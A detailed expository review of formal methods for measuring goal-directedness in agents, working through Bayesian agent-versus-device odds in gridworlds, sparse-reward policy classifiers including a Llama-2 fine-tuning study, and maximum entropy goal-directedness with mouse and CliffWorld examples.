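The experiments use a gridworld, a simple maze of square cells. A triangle moves up, down, left or right unless a wall blocks it, and red, green, blue and magenta balloons sit at fixed places. The experimenters choose the triangle's path, and the program estimates which kind of system would have produced it.

The agent mixture has four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the program finds the best moves in every cell by solving the Markov decision process with a reward of 1 for reaching that balloon and 0 elsewhere.

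A device reacts to its last action and the kind of cell in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or a balloon of one of four colours. That makes 24 contexts. A fixed rule assigns one of four actions to each context, so there are 4²⁴ such rules, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. The device mixture also allows for errors by giving each context its own unknown probabilities for the four actions, with a uniform prior over them. The predicted probability of an action is then (n + 1)/(N + 4), where n is the number of times the action has already occurred in that context and N is the number of previous visits to the context. On one path, the triangle faced a wall after moving up four times and went right each time. The device mixture gives these four moves probabilities of 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7, which multiply to 1/35. Choosing uniformly at random among the four directions would give 1/256.

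Orseau and colleagues report each result as a negative log likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the path's probability, with the sign reversed, so lower numbers mean better prediction. Raising e to the power of the difference between the two numbers gives the odds.

| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
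| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

For the wall-turning path, Orseau and colleagues report a smaller final gap, 17.24, which does not match their two likelihoods. The odds in the table come from the likelihoods, but both figures overwhelmingly favor a device.

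The agent description of the straight path is more probable than the device description, even though a device also predicts the path fairly well because the triangle mostly keeps going in the same direction. The agent description has the advantage because a single goal determines which way to turn at every corner, while a device has to learn a separate reaction for each context.

### How the rival model changes the verdict

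The random walk shows a weakness of comparing only two hypotheses. A model that gives four actions equal probability has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.39, per step, which comes to 138.6 over 100 steps. Both the device and agent mixtures predict the walk worse than that. The device still gets a probability of 0.92, because the two probabilities must sum to one and the agent mixture does worse than the device mixture. If pure chance were a third hypothesis with the same prior probability, its posterior probability would be about 95 per cent.

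The device mixture includes random behaviour but gives it little weight, because it spreads its prior over every tendency the triangle might have in every context. It loses probability whenever it predicts a tendency that does not appear. The agent mixture learns only one error rate for each goal, but no single rate describes a random walker exactly. Orseau and colleagues found that the best-fitting value was about 0.6, which lies between the 1/2 and the 3/4 that different cells would require. This mismatch probably explains part of the agent mixture's extra loss. The 0.92 therefore indicates which of two poor models fits less badly, and provides hardly any information about the triangle.

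A strong alternative explanation can also make a real goal look less certain. The slow route to the blue balloon took 66 steps and has a negative log probability of 91.5 under chance. If chance were the only alternative, the odds in favour of an agent would be about 280 million to 1. The device mixture reduces them to 98,000 to 1 because some of the regularity in the journey comes from the triangle's tendency to keep moving in the same direction.

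When the triangle follows the walls, it can seem to want to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues point out that this impression fades once someone states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right", which predicts the path without any goal. But their experiment does not quite test whether the triangle has a wall-avoiding goal, because the agent mixture contains only four balloon goals. Its poor result of 45.55 shows only that the triangle was not heading for a balloon. Including a wall-avoiding goal would have made the comparison closer, though the device model might still have predicted the path better, because in open space such a goal would leave several directions equally good and so predict little.

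The table below shows how the choice of rival affects the probability that the walker on the line of nine cells is an agent, starting from even odds. It uses the same eight starting cells as before, averages over ε and compares the nine goals with each of three rivals. The first is the coin. The second is a device that steps right with the same unknown probability everywhere. The third is a device that can sense which side of cell 5 it is on and has a separate unknown probability of stepping right for each side.

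| Walker | Against the coin | Against one habit | Against a habit for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads for cell 5 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Erratic | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Always steps right | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The walker that always steps right is rated a likely agent when the alternative is a coin, but not when it is a device with a habit. The walker that heads for cell 5 is rated a likely agent against both, but its score drops to 0.42 when the device can sense which side of that cell it is on. "Go right when left of cell 5, and left when right of it" is a thermostat's rule, and the near-even result fits Dennett's treatment of the thermostat as a borderline case. Each walker's steps are identical in all three columns, and only the class of devices changes. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* states that the method assumes the observer already has well-defined classes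 of agents and non-agents.

One way to choose the goal-free class is to start from known non-purposive causes of behaviour, such as habit in animals and people. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing. Rats with extensive training kept pressing for food that now made them ill, so a goal of getting food no longer predicted what they did. Before the food was paired with illness, habit and a goal of getting food would have predicted much the same behaviour.

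A longer record of the same routine would not have separated them, but a change in the environment did. The gridworld experiments don't include such a change, since each verdict is based on a single path in a fixed maze. Gershman and colleagues also found that people are slow to consider habit. They showed 264 adults a commuter taking the same route home either twice or eight times, then opened a shortcut. After two repetitions, 94 per cent predicted that the commuter would take the shortcut, and after eight, 86 per cent predicted the same. People may therefore see purpose too readily for their intuitions to serve as the standard for choosing a rival model.

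### Changing goals along the way

A system may also change goals over time. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people allow for this. Sixteen participants watched animated dots move through a maze with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was at various points. A model in which the dot has one fixed goal correlated with their ratings at 0.82, and a model in which it can change its goal after any step correlated at 0.97. When another sixteen people saw the whole path and judged what the dot had been aiming for earlier, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.95.

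Baker and colleagues use a constant probability of changing goals, while Orseau and colleagues use the switching prior, a technique from data compression. Veness, Ng and colleagues used it in *Context Tree Switching* (2011) to combine predictors when the best one may change partway through a sequence. The prior averages over every possible sequence of goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) of switching after step t, so a change is quite likely at the start and becomes less likely as the walk continues.

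Four goals and 60 steps give 4⁶⁰ sequences, but the program can average over all of them by keeping one weight per goal. After each step it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplies them by t/(t + 1), and shares the remaining 1/(t + 1) equally among the goals. The weight of a goal whose predictions were poor can then recover quickly when the triangle turns towards that goal. The method does not combine well with the closed form for ε, so Orseau and colleagues use 50 evenly spaced values of ε instead of the integral.

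Allowing the goal to change adds little to the negative log likelihood. The prior probability of no switch in T steps is (1/2) × (2/3) × … × T/(T + 1), or 1/(T + 1), so if the triangle never changes its goal, the increase for a 60-step walk is ln 61, or about 4.1. For a single switch among four goals in 60 steps, the bound that Veness and colleagues prove for their version is about 11.

In the gridworld test, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns towards the green one before reaching the first. The device model scores 64.49, where lower is better. An agent with a fixed goal scores 92.14, because much of the path is a detour whichever balloon it wanted, so the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. An agent that can switch goals scores 30.30, which makes the odds about 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 that the triangle is an agent. One change to the goal model therefore reverses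 an apparently overwhelming result. The odds are this large because they don't include any doubt about whether the two families of models are the right ones.

The comparison is also uneven, because the agent can change its goal but the device cannot change its rule. A device that followed one table of reactions for the first part of the walk and another for the rest might have done better than 64.49.

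A model that allows a new goal at every step can account for any path. Comparing models by the probability they give to the observed paths partly penalizes this flexibility. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, the log probability of all the paths was −773.6 under a model with a fixed goal, −641.9 with goals that change occasionally and −778.5 with goals that can change freely at every step. The last model did slightly worse than the fixed-goal model because it predicts very little about the next step. In their third experiment, the dots made consistent detours through the same place, and a model with subgoals gave the paths the highest log probability, −236.5. In all three experiments, the model that gave the paths the highest probability also best matched people's judgements.

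Baker and colleagues already proposed extending this comparison to the choice between intentional and non-intentional explanations of motion. People seem to make related judgements easily. *Mental inference*, by Burger and Jara-Ettinger, models how people attribute minds as Bayesian inference over different kinds of mind. It found that people watching short animations could accurately infer an agent's mental capacities within a few seconds. Orseau and colleagues did not compare their results with human judgements, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

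### Objections and replies

Orseau and colleagues present their devices as a counterpart of Dennett's physical stance, in which an observer predicts a system from the laws of physics and its physical make-up. But a table of reactions to walls and balloons is closer to Dennett's design stance, which Orseau and colleagues explicitly leave out. In that stance, an observer predicts a system by assuming that its parts work as designed. The table doesn't really fit the design stance either, since it assumes nothing about what the triangle is for. The name makes no difference to the calculation, which only needs a rival that predicts without using a goal. In these experiments, "device" means only that a table with 24 contexts predicted the path better than the four balloons did as possible goals, not that physics explains the path.

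The factor C prevents a more serious problem with the goals, in which a constant reward would fit any behaviour perfectly and win every comparison because it makes every action optimal. When all four actions are optimal, each gets a probability of at most 1/4, so a constant reward predicts no better than chance. It does slightly worse, because the formula still assigns a probability of ε to mistakes that cannot happen, and averaging over ε then makes the probability of the observed behaviour T + 1 times lower than under chance.

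Other goals fit too well, because an observer can always invent a reward for making exactly the moves that the system made. McGregor and colleagues prove more generally that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some goal and environment. In the simplest case, the system believes that any other action would permanently destroy its chance of success. They describe the theorem as a challenge for the 2018 method, since being optimal for some goal doesn't distinguish agents from anything else.

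A prior that favours simple goals answers part of this challenge. A goal that lists 66 moves in four directions takes 132 bits to write down. If the prior halves with each extra bit, the goal has a prior probability of 2⁻¹³², the same as the probability of making those 66 moves by chance. Even if the invented goal fits the moves perfectly, it therefore has no advantage over the hypothesis that they were random. The prior is less effective against a goal that has a short description but only restates a device's rule.

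The general theory has its own penalty on complex goals, which is hard to justify. Orseau and colleagues worry that if the device prior also penalises slow computation, everything may look like an agent, because the time agent models spend planning isn't penalised. They suggest giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2⁻²ℓ instead of 2⁻ℓ. The factor of two in the exponent doesn't follow from their argument, and the penalty applies to real goals as well as invented ones, reducing the odds for a 20-bit goal by a factor of about a million. However, the experiments don't use this penalty, so it doesn't affect the gridworld results.

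The odds depend on the experimenters' choice of four goals. That choice is reasonable in a maze where the balloons are the only objects and the observer fixes the list before seeing the path, but it gives little guidance for systems whose possible goals nobody can list. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. Samplers such as ValueWalk can search much larger spaces of rewards, but they do not supply the evidence (the marginal likelihood) needed to compute the odds.

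Finally, the method measures success at least as much as effort. An average chess player tries to win against a grandmaster but loses every game. An error rate of ε describes this player poorly, because the mistakes come from not seeing far enough ahead rather than from random slips spread evenly over the legal moves. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on imperfect reasoning and mistaken beliefs, gives the example of a wasp caught in a trap baited with sugar water. The goal of being in the trap predicts the wasp's path better than the goal of collecting sugar. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal.

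The gridworld results offer a partial defence. The triangle that took the slow route to the blue balloon was still classified as an agent, because its play need not be near-perfect as long as a goal predicts its moves well relative to the rival explanation. The general theory also allows an agent to be uncertain about its environment and learn about it, although the experiments assume that the triangle knows the maze. *Goal-directedness* proposes also adding limits on reasoning, knowledge and belief to the goal model. One candidate explanation of a wasp's behaviour would then be that it wants sugar but cannot recognise a trap. Each added limit makes the explanation more complex and lowers its prior probability, so it has to improve the predictions enough to compensate.

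## How probable a policy is under sparse random rewards

The agent-device odds require a list of goals, which an observer often lacks. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* replaces the list with randomly drawn rewards, and compares how often a policy is optimal for such a reward with how often it would be picked at random. This is another evidence ratio, but its prior favours sparse rewards, its goal-free alternative is a random choice of policy, and it makes almost no allowance for error. It also scores a whole policy, with an action for every state, whereas Orseau and colleagues scored a single path.

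### Three ways to draw a policy

The environment is a Markov decision process with no reward attached, and each policy prescribes one fixed action per state. Xu and Rivera draw policies in three ways:

- Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random in every state, so all policies are equally likely.
- Uniform reward sampling gives every transition, meaning a step from one state to another by a given action, an independent random reward between −1 and 1. It then picks a policy that is optimal for this dense reward.
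- Uniform sparsity sampling does the same with rewards on only k randomly chosen transitions and nothing, or almost nothing, on the others.

The score of a policy π is then, for example,

G(π) = P(π | sparse random reward) / P(π | uniform choice of policy).

The numerator is the evidence for the policy when β is infinite. Sparsity is a proxy for simplicity, because a reward on a few transitions takes less work to specify than a reward on all of them. Xu and Rivera also use two other ratios, one comparing dense rewards with random policies and one comparing sparse rewards with dense rewards.

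On the line of nine cells there are 2⁹, or 512, policies. Suppose the random reward is as sparse as possible, with a single positive reward in one cell. Only ten policies are optimal for at least one such reward, and each steps right up to some point on the line and left beyond it. The walker that always heads for cell 5 follows one of these, whichever way it steps in cell 5. Its policy has probability 1/9 under the sparse rewards and 1/512 under blind choice, so its score is 512/9, or about 57. If it stepped the wrong way only in cell 2, its score would be zero. The erratic walker also scores zero, but its score is positive under dense rewards, because the four-cell reward described earlier and rewards close to it make all its observed steps optimal. Under the sparse rewards, the agent wired to step right everywhere scores about 57, the same as the walker with a goal, because a blind choice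 of policy is as weak an alternative as the coin.

Xu and Rivera describe a more tolerant version, in which the observer first draws an error level ε and then a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible, but their experiments on small environments use exactly optimal policies.

The score depends only on how actions affect later rewards. If an agent cared only about its next step, and each transition had an independent random reward, every action would be equally likely to be best, so all policies would be equally probable and score exactly 1. Xu and Rivera's looser argument that short-sighted policies should score low is exact in this special case.

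### Turning a classifier into a ratio

Computing the numerator directly would mean finding what share of all reward functions make the policy optimal. That share is usually tiny, and a minute change in the reward can change which policy is optimal. Xu and Rivera therefore estimate the ratio by training a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies by two of the sampling methods, and the classifier learns to tell which method produced each one. Write p for the policy's probability under random rewards and q for its probability under blind choice. With equal numbers of each, the probability c that the policy came from a random reward is p / (p + q), as in the agent-device calculation with even prior odds, so

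c / (1 − c) = p / q = G(π).

A classifier output of 0.5 gives a score of 1, and an output of 0.9 gives a score of 9. The walker's score of 57 would need an output of 0.983, while 0.99 would give a score of 99, so small errors in outputs near 1 change the score a lot. Xu and Rivera suggest estimating high scores in stages, by multiplying the sparse-to-dense ratio by the dense-to-random ratio.

The derivation assumes a perfect classifier that takes the whole policy and environment as input. A classifier given only a few summary features can at best learn the average score of all policies that share them. If the only feature were the number of cells where a walker steps right, a single-minded walker and an erratic one with the same count would get the same score.

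### Ten thousand small environments

For the main experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random environments with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.9. Every transition was deterministic, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that led straight back to it. For half of the environments, they computed an optimal policy for a random sparse reward, and they assigned random policies to the rest. They then trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to tell the optimal policies from the random ones without using the rewards as input.

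The most useful feature was whether the policy takes self-loops, followed by the number of states directly reachable from those it visits, and then the number of steps before it enters a loop of any length. Optimal policies took fewer self-loops and passed through states with more exits. Combining features raised accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and the neural network did no better than the logistic regression.

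The discount explains why self-loops are so informative. A self-loop that gives a reward of 0.5 per step is worth 5 in total after discounting. If a neighbouring state has a self-loop that gives 0.9 per step, moving there is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, even if the move itself gives no reward. An optimal policy therefore stays put in only a few good states, whereas a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of all states on average. Xu and Rivera connect the result with Alexander Turner and colleagues' theory that optimal policies tend to keep their options open and so to seek power. The result does fit the theory, but this is unsurprising because the classifier learned from optimal policies, which are what the theory describes. The agreement therefore isn't independent evidence that the score measures goal-directedness.

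The same classifiers failed to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones. An earlier account of the experiment, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024), gives the likely reason. The number of rewarded transitions, k, was equally likely to be any number from 1 to the total, so the "sparse" rewards covered about half of the transitions on average. With 40 state-action pairs, only one draw in ten puts rewards on four or fewer. Xu, Ngo and Soto found that the sparse and dense versions of the score were nearly equal.

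This makes the failure weak evidence against sparsity as a sign of goals, but it also removes the evidence in favour. The sparse-to-random ratio is the sparse-to-dense ratio times the dense-to-random ratio. If the sparse-to-dense ratio is close to 1, the classifier succeeded entirely by detecting that a policy was optimal for some reward, simple or not. Making the rewards much sparser brings back the problem on the line, where 502 of 512 policies score zero. Xu, Ngo and Soto mention the same problem for k = 1 and say they do not know the most principled way to choose k.

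In less structured environments, even optimal and random policies were hard to tell apart. Xu and Rivera drew the transition probabilities for each state and action at random, then solved the environment for 10,000 random rewards. The optimal policies were spread almost uniformly. The most common one appeared between one and three times, and sparser rewards did not make the spread less even. Random deterministic environments gave a similar, slightly weaker result. This is probably because, when every action leads to much the same mixture of states, the actions differ mainly in their immediate rewards, which are random. The agent is then close to one that cares only about its next step, and every policy scores about 1.

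However, the test was fairly coarse. If these environments also had 10 states and 4 actions, there were 4¹⁰ possible policies, or about a million. Ten thousand uniform draws would produce about 48 matching pairs and rarely a triple, which fits the reported result. But a policy with a score of 100 would also appear only about once on average. The finding also can't hold for extremely sparse rewards. A single positive reward on one of 40 state-action pairs allows at most 40 optimal policies, barring ties, so each would appear about 250 times.

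Even so, the result shows that the score depends on the environment, which affects any use of it. An agent that pursues one goal flawlessly can score close to 1 because most goals produce no characteristic behaviour in its environment. A low score may therefore reflect the environment rather than the agent.

### The taxi that drove the wrong way

In Taxi, a standard test environment with 500 states and 6 actions, a taxi collects a passenger and delivers them to a destination. Xu and Rivera used Q-learning, which estimates action values by trial and error, instead of exact solutions. They trained 50 policies on rewards in about 1 per cent of the states and 50 on rewards in all of them. Graph neural networks, which process the environment as a web of connected states, learned to tell the two groups apart. Their test loss was below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so training on rewards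 this sparse does leave a detectable difference in the policy.

Xu and Rivera then tested whether the difference had anything to do with goals. They took policies trained on the game's normal reward and changed 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings hardly changed. Next, throughout these altered policies, they swapped north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. A taxi that had been driving towards something now drove away from it, yet its rating still did not change. The swap mostly preserved whether the taxi stayed where it was. Xu and Rivera conclude that their classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays put, and they call the tests of generalisation inconclusive.

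The scrambling test comes from a stricter idea of coherence. A commenter on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* pointed out that a reward function can make any policy optimal only if it can reward each step separately. If only distant outcomes count, a policy can be inconsistent. For example, it might move from A to B when it could have stayed at A, and from B to A when it could have stayed at B. No ranking of the two states by their long-run prospects fits both choices, unless the agent is indifferent between them.

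*Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), an earlier report on Taxi, comes closer to this idea by putting the sparse rewards only on states that end an episode. Its classifiers rated the test policies broadly as expected. They rated policies trained on the normal game as sparse up to about 10,000 training episodes, after which the ratings began to fall. The later paper put the sparse rewards on randomly chosen states, and its classifiers rated such policies firmly as dense however long they had trained. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because a taxi can earn the delivery reward only once, whereas a policy trained on random rewards can collect them repeatedly. Raising the share of rewarded states from 1 to 10 per cent moved all the ratings markedly towards sparse. Whether the classifiers rate a policy as sparse therefore depends on where the experimenter places the random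 rewards and how many there are.

Another difficulty is that policies trained on truly sparse goals often fail. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trains agents in gridworlds that pay a reward only at the goal, then traces where each policy leads from every starting state. Some failed policies end in cycles or settle in places other than the goal. A classifier trained on exactly optimal policies treats self-loops as a sign of randomness, so it would tend to mistake these partly trained policies for random ones.

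### A loss on a few tokens

For language models, Xu and Rivera could neither list the states nor solve for an optimal policy, so they looked for an analogue of sparse reward in training. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The dense version learned from its prediction error on every token (a word or piece of a word), while the sparse versions learned from only one or ten random tokens per text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish dense from sparse versions by their internal activations. On models fine-tuned on another set of maths problems, Orca-Math, the classifier rated the one-token model as the sparsest, then the ten-token model, then the dense one. Accuracy for the dense loss was above 70 per cent.

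The analogy with sparse reward is poor. Suppose a text has N tokens with prediction errors ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N, and training uses the mean error on n of them, chosen at random. Averaged over all possible choices, this is

(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_N) / N,

which is exactly the dense loss. Both versions therefore have the same objective, and the sparse one merely gets a noisier estimate of it at each step. On the line, by contrast, moving from a reward in every cell to a reward in one cell changes which policies are optimal.

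*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) distinguishes spatial sparsity, where the agent must hit a small target to earn much reward, from temporal sparsity, where reward depends on many actions together, so it is hard to tell which ones earned it. The token loss is sparse in neither sense, because the training data supply the right token and each error belongs to one known prediction. A reward for the final answer alone, after the model has written its own solution, would fit these definitions much more closely.

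The implementation may also be flawed. The printed code selects random tokens in two separate calls, one for the model's predictions and one for the correct answers. Unless both calls select the same positions, the sparse models were trained to predict tokens from elsewhere in the text, and the classifier may have detected the resulting damage.

Xu and Rivera also tested a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one of two responses. The classifier labelled it sparse with about 66 per cent accuracy, which they took as tentative support because the method updates the model once per text. But the method's loss sums the log probabilities of every token in both responses, so it is hardly sparse in the sense used in the fine-tuning experiment. *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* had predicted that models trained this way would not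 look very coherent. If either outcome could have counted as a success, the result is weak evidence of whether the classifier works.

The classifier may simply detect how fine-tuning has altered the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. The average change in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text was enough to reveal the subject. An AI investigator with access to these changes identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Xu and Rivera used the same problems for sparse and dense training, so their classifier could not have separated the two by subject, but it could have done so by the strength of the traces. Noisier updates may leave fainter or more irregular traces,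 which would produce the observed order of one token, ten tokens and all tokens. The classifier also improved as fine-tuning went on, as would be expected if it relied on these traces. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it may have learned quirks of the fine-tuning process. One could check by training a model on every token with artificial noise added to its updates and seeing whether the classifier calls it sparse, which would mean that it was detecting noise.

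Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that different systems, or even one system, can implement the same goal in many ways, so there is no common pattern for a probe of internal states to find. As an illustration, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and tested whether further classifiers could identify the task from the raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. This experiment is only loosely relevant to Xu and Rivera's work, because activations are often easier to read than weights and telling two tasks apart is different from detecting whether a system has any goal. The objection also doesn't affect the original ratio, which depends only on the policy. It is a reason against applying the ratio to activations, because two systems with the same policy could then get different scores.

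## Best-fit prediction without a prior over rewards

Every score described so far requires the observer to choose a probability distribution over goals or rewards before seeing the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues' maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) does not. It finds the utility function (their term for a reward function) and the rationality parameter β that together best predict a policy, then subtracts the accuracy of guessing each action at random from the accuracy of that prediction. The larger the difference, the more goal-directed the policy counts as being.

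In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) calls for definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough to measure both in an AI system. MEG is a candidate for goals but not for beliefs, because it assumes, like the standard Bayesian model, that the agent knows how its environment works.

### The mouse and the cheese

A utility function does not determine how competently an agent pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average utility that some policy could achieve in the environment, from the worst to the best. For each of these levels, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This is the principle of maximum entropy, and it means that the model assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is then

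MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | o_D) − ln(1/|D|) ) ].

Π_U is the set containing the most random policy for each level of average utility. The sum runs over the agent's decisions D, o_D is what the agent observes before decision D, and |D| is the number of options at that decision. E_π averages over the situations and actions that π produces.

In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. The mouse sees where the cheese is and makes one move. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With a single decision, the most random policies follow the Boltzmann rule, so the predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is

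e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. The formula gives 0.8 when e^(2β) = 4, so the best β is ln 2. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess has a log probability of ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the best β is infinite, the log probability of its moves is zero, and it scores 0.69.

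### Fitting β over many steps

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do later. The Boltzmann rule of 2007 assumes that the agent will act perfectly from the next step on. MEG uses what MacDermott and colleagues call a soft-optimal policy, which expects the agent to keep acting noisily. For a finite number of steps, three equations define it for positive β:

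Q(s, a) = U(s) + average of V(s′) over the possible next states s′

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a))

π_β(a | s) = exp(β (Q(s, a) − V(s)))

At the last step, Q equals the utility, and the program works backwards from there using soft value iteration. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that this procedure replaces the hard maximum of ordinary planning with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which acts as a soft maximum. V(s) equals the average action value under the noisy policy plus a bonus for randomness. For example, with β at 1 and two actions worth 1 each, V(s) is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, so states that leave several good options open get slightly higher values.

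The model maximises causal entropy, which measures the randomness of each decision given only what the agent knows at the time. Gleave and Toyer show that in environments with chance events, the entropy of whole trajectories also includes the environment's randomness, so a model that maximised it would favour actions with uncertain, possibly risky, outcomes.

The program finds β by gradient ascent, and the gradient has a simple form:

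(average utility of the real policy) − (average utility of the soft-optimal policy).

β rises if the agent does better than the model predicts and falls if it does worse. The mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At β = 0, the model predicts random moves with an average utility of zero, so the gradient is 0.6. With a step size of 1, β becomes 0.6, at which the model's average utility is 0.54. The next step raises β to 0.66, and the process converges on ln 2, where both averages are 0.6. Predictive accuracy is a concave function of β, so the process can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. For the mouse that always heads for the cheese, β grows without limit, but the score still converges to 0.69.

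### Three properties

MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by any nonzero number, leaves the score unchanged. If every utility doubles, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. If β were fixed at 1, rescaling the utilities would change the score. For a mouse that always heads for the cheese, doubling them would raise the predictive accuracy from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would look more goal-directed even though its preference was the same. For the mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, doubling would lower the accuracy from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing.

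The multiplier can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and never getting the cheese is as unlikely to be an accident as always getting it. They also suggest a version that gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than random choice.

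The score is at least zero, because random choice is always one of the candidate models, and at most the sum of ln |D| over the decisions. A policy reaches this upper bound if it is the only optimal one. Ties between optimal actions therefore lower the maximum score. A mouse that always takes the left of two equally good routes does not score higher for its consistency, because the utility function does not predict it. But on the line of nine cells, the agent wired to step right everywhere reaches the maximum for a reward in cell 9, because the reward's predictions are again compared with random choice.

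Finally, the score is zero for any utility function that the agent's decisions cannot affect. All policies then have the same average utility, and the most random of them chooses actions at random. Rajcic and Søgaard object that if there is no cheese in the maze, every strategy is optimal and wandering is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. They acknowledge that the score here is zero, but add that no behaviour could score higher, so all behaviours count as equally directed towards the cheese. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and argue that the result depends on how one formalises "affecting" the utility.

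Neither case is much of a problem for the arithmetic. If every move leads to the same utility, the score is zero, and the proof applies whether or not the diagram has an arrow from the move to the outcome. But the examples show that a zero can mean either that the mouse doesn't want the cheese or that it wants the cheese and can't reach it.

### When the utility function is unknown

An observer who doesn't know what the agent might want can maximise over a class of utility functions as well as over β. MacDermott and colleagues define the class by choosing target variables, which are the features of the world that the utility may depend on. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can only prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or be indifferent. The first two preferences get the same score because their utility functions differ only by a negative multiplier.

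In larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the program adjusts the network's weights along with β. The gradient for the weights again compares averages over the real policy with averages over the model's policy. This procedure is close to maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer show to be a form of maximum likelihood estimation. Their method returns the best-fitting reward, whereas MEG measures how well that reward fits. Because the search over network weights may stop at a local maximum, the program gives only a lower bound on MEG.

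A theorem about intermediate goals limits what we can learn from the score. Suppose the cheese is always in the same place, and the mouse's moves affect whether it is fed only through where it ends up. Then the mouse scores at least as high for its final position as for being fed. We can give each position a utility equal to the average amount of food it leads to. Every policy then has the same average utility as it would if utility were the amount of food, so a model that uses positions can make every prediction that a model using food can, and perhaps better ones.

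MacDermott and colleagues prove this only for cases where the intermediate variable accounts for the whole connection between the agent's decisions and its goal. Otherwise, the agent may want different means in different circumstances. In the corridor, where the cheese may be at either end, a mouse that always gets it scores 0.69 for getting the cheese but zero for its final position, because it finishes at each end half the time.

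Where the theorem applies, MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an observer need not look far into the future, because an agent with a goal for next week must also appear goal-directed about tomorrow. But in these cases a means to the agent's goal scores at least as high as the goal itself, so the highest score may not identify what the agent ultimately wants.

### The cliff experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff squares along the top row between them. Each step gives a reward of 10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent up an extra square.

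The first experiment used ε-greedy policies, which take a random action with probability ε. "Known goal" is the score for the environment's own reward, and "unknown goal" is the best score that a small neural network found among utility functions over squares.

| ε | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
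| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

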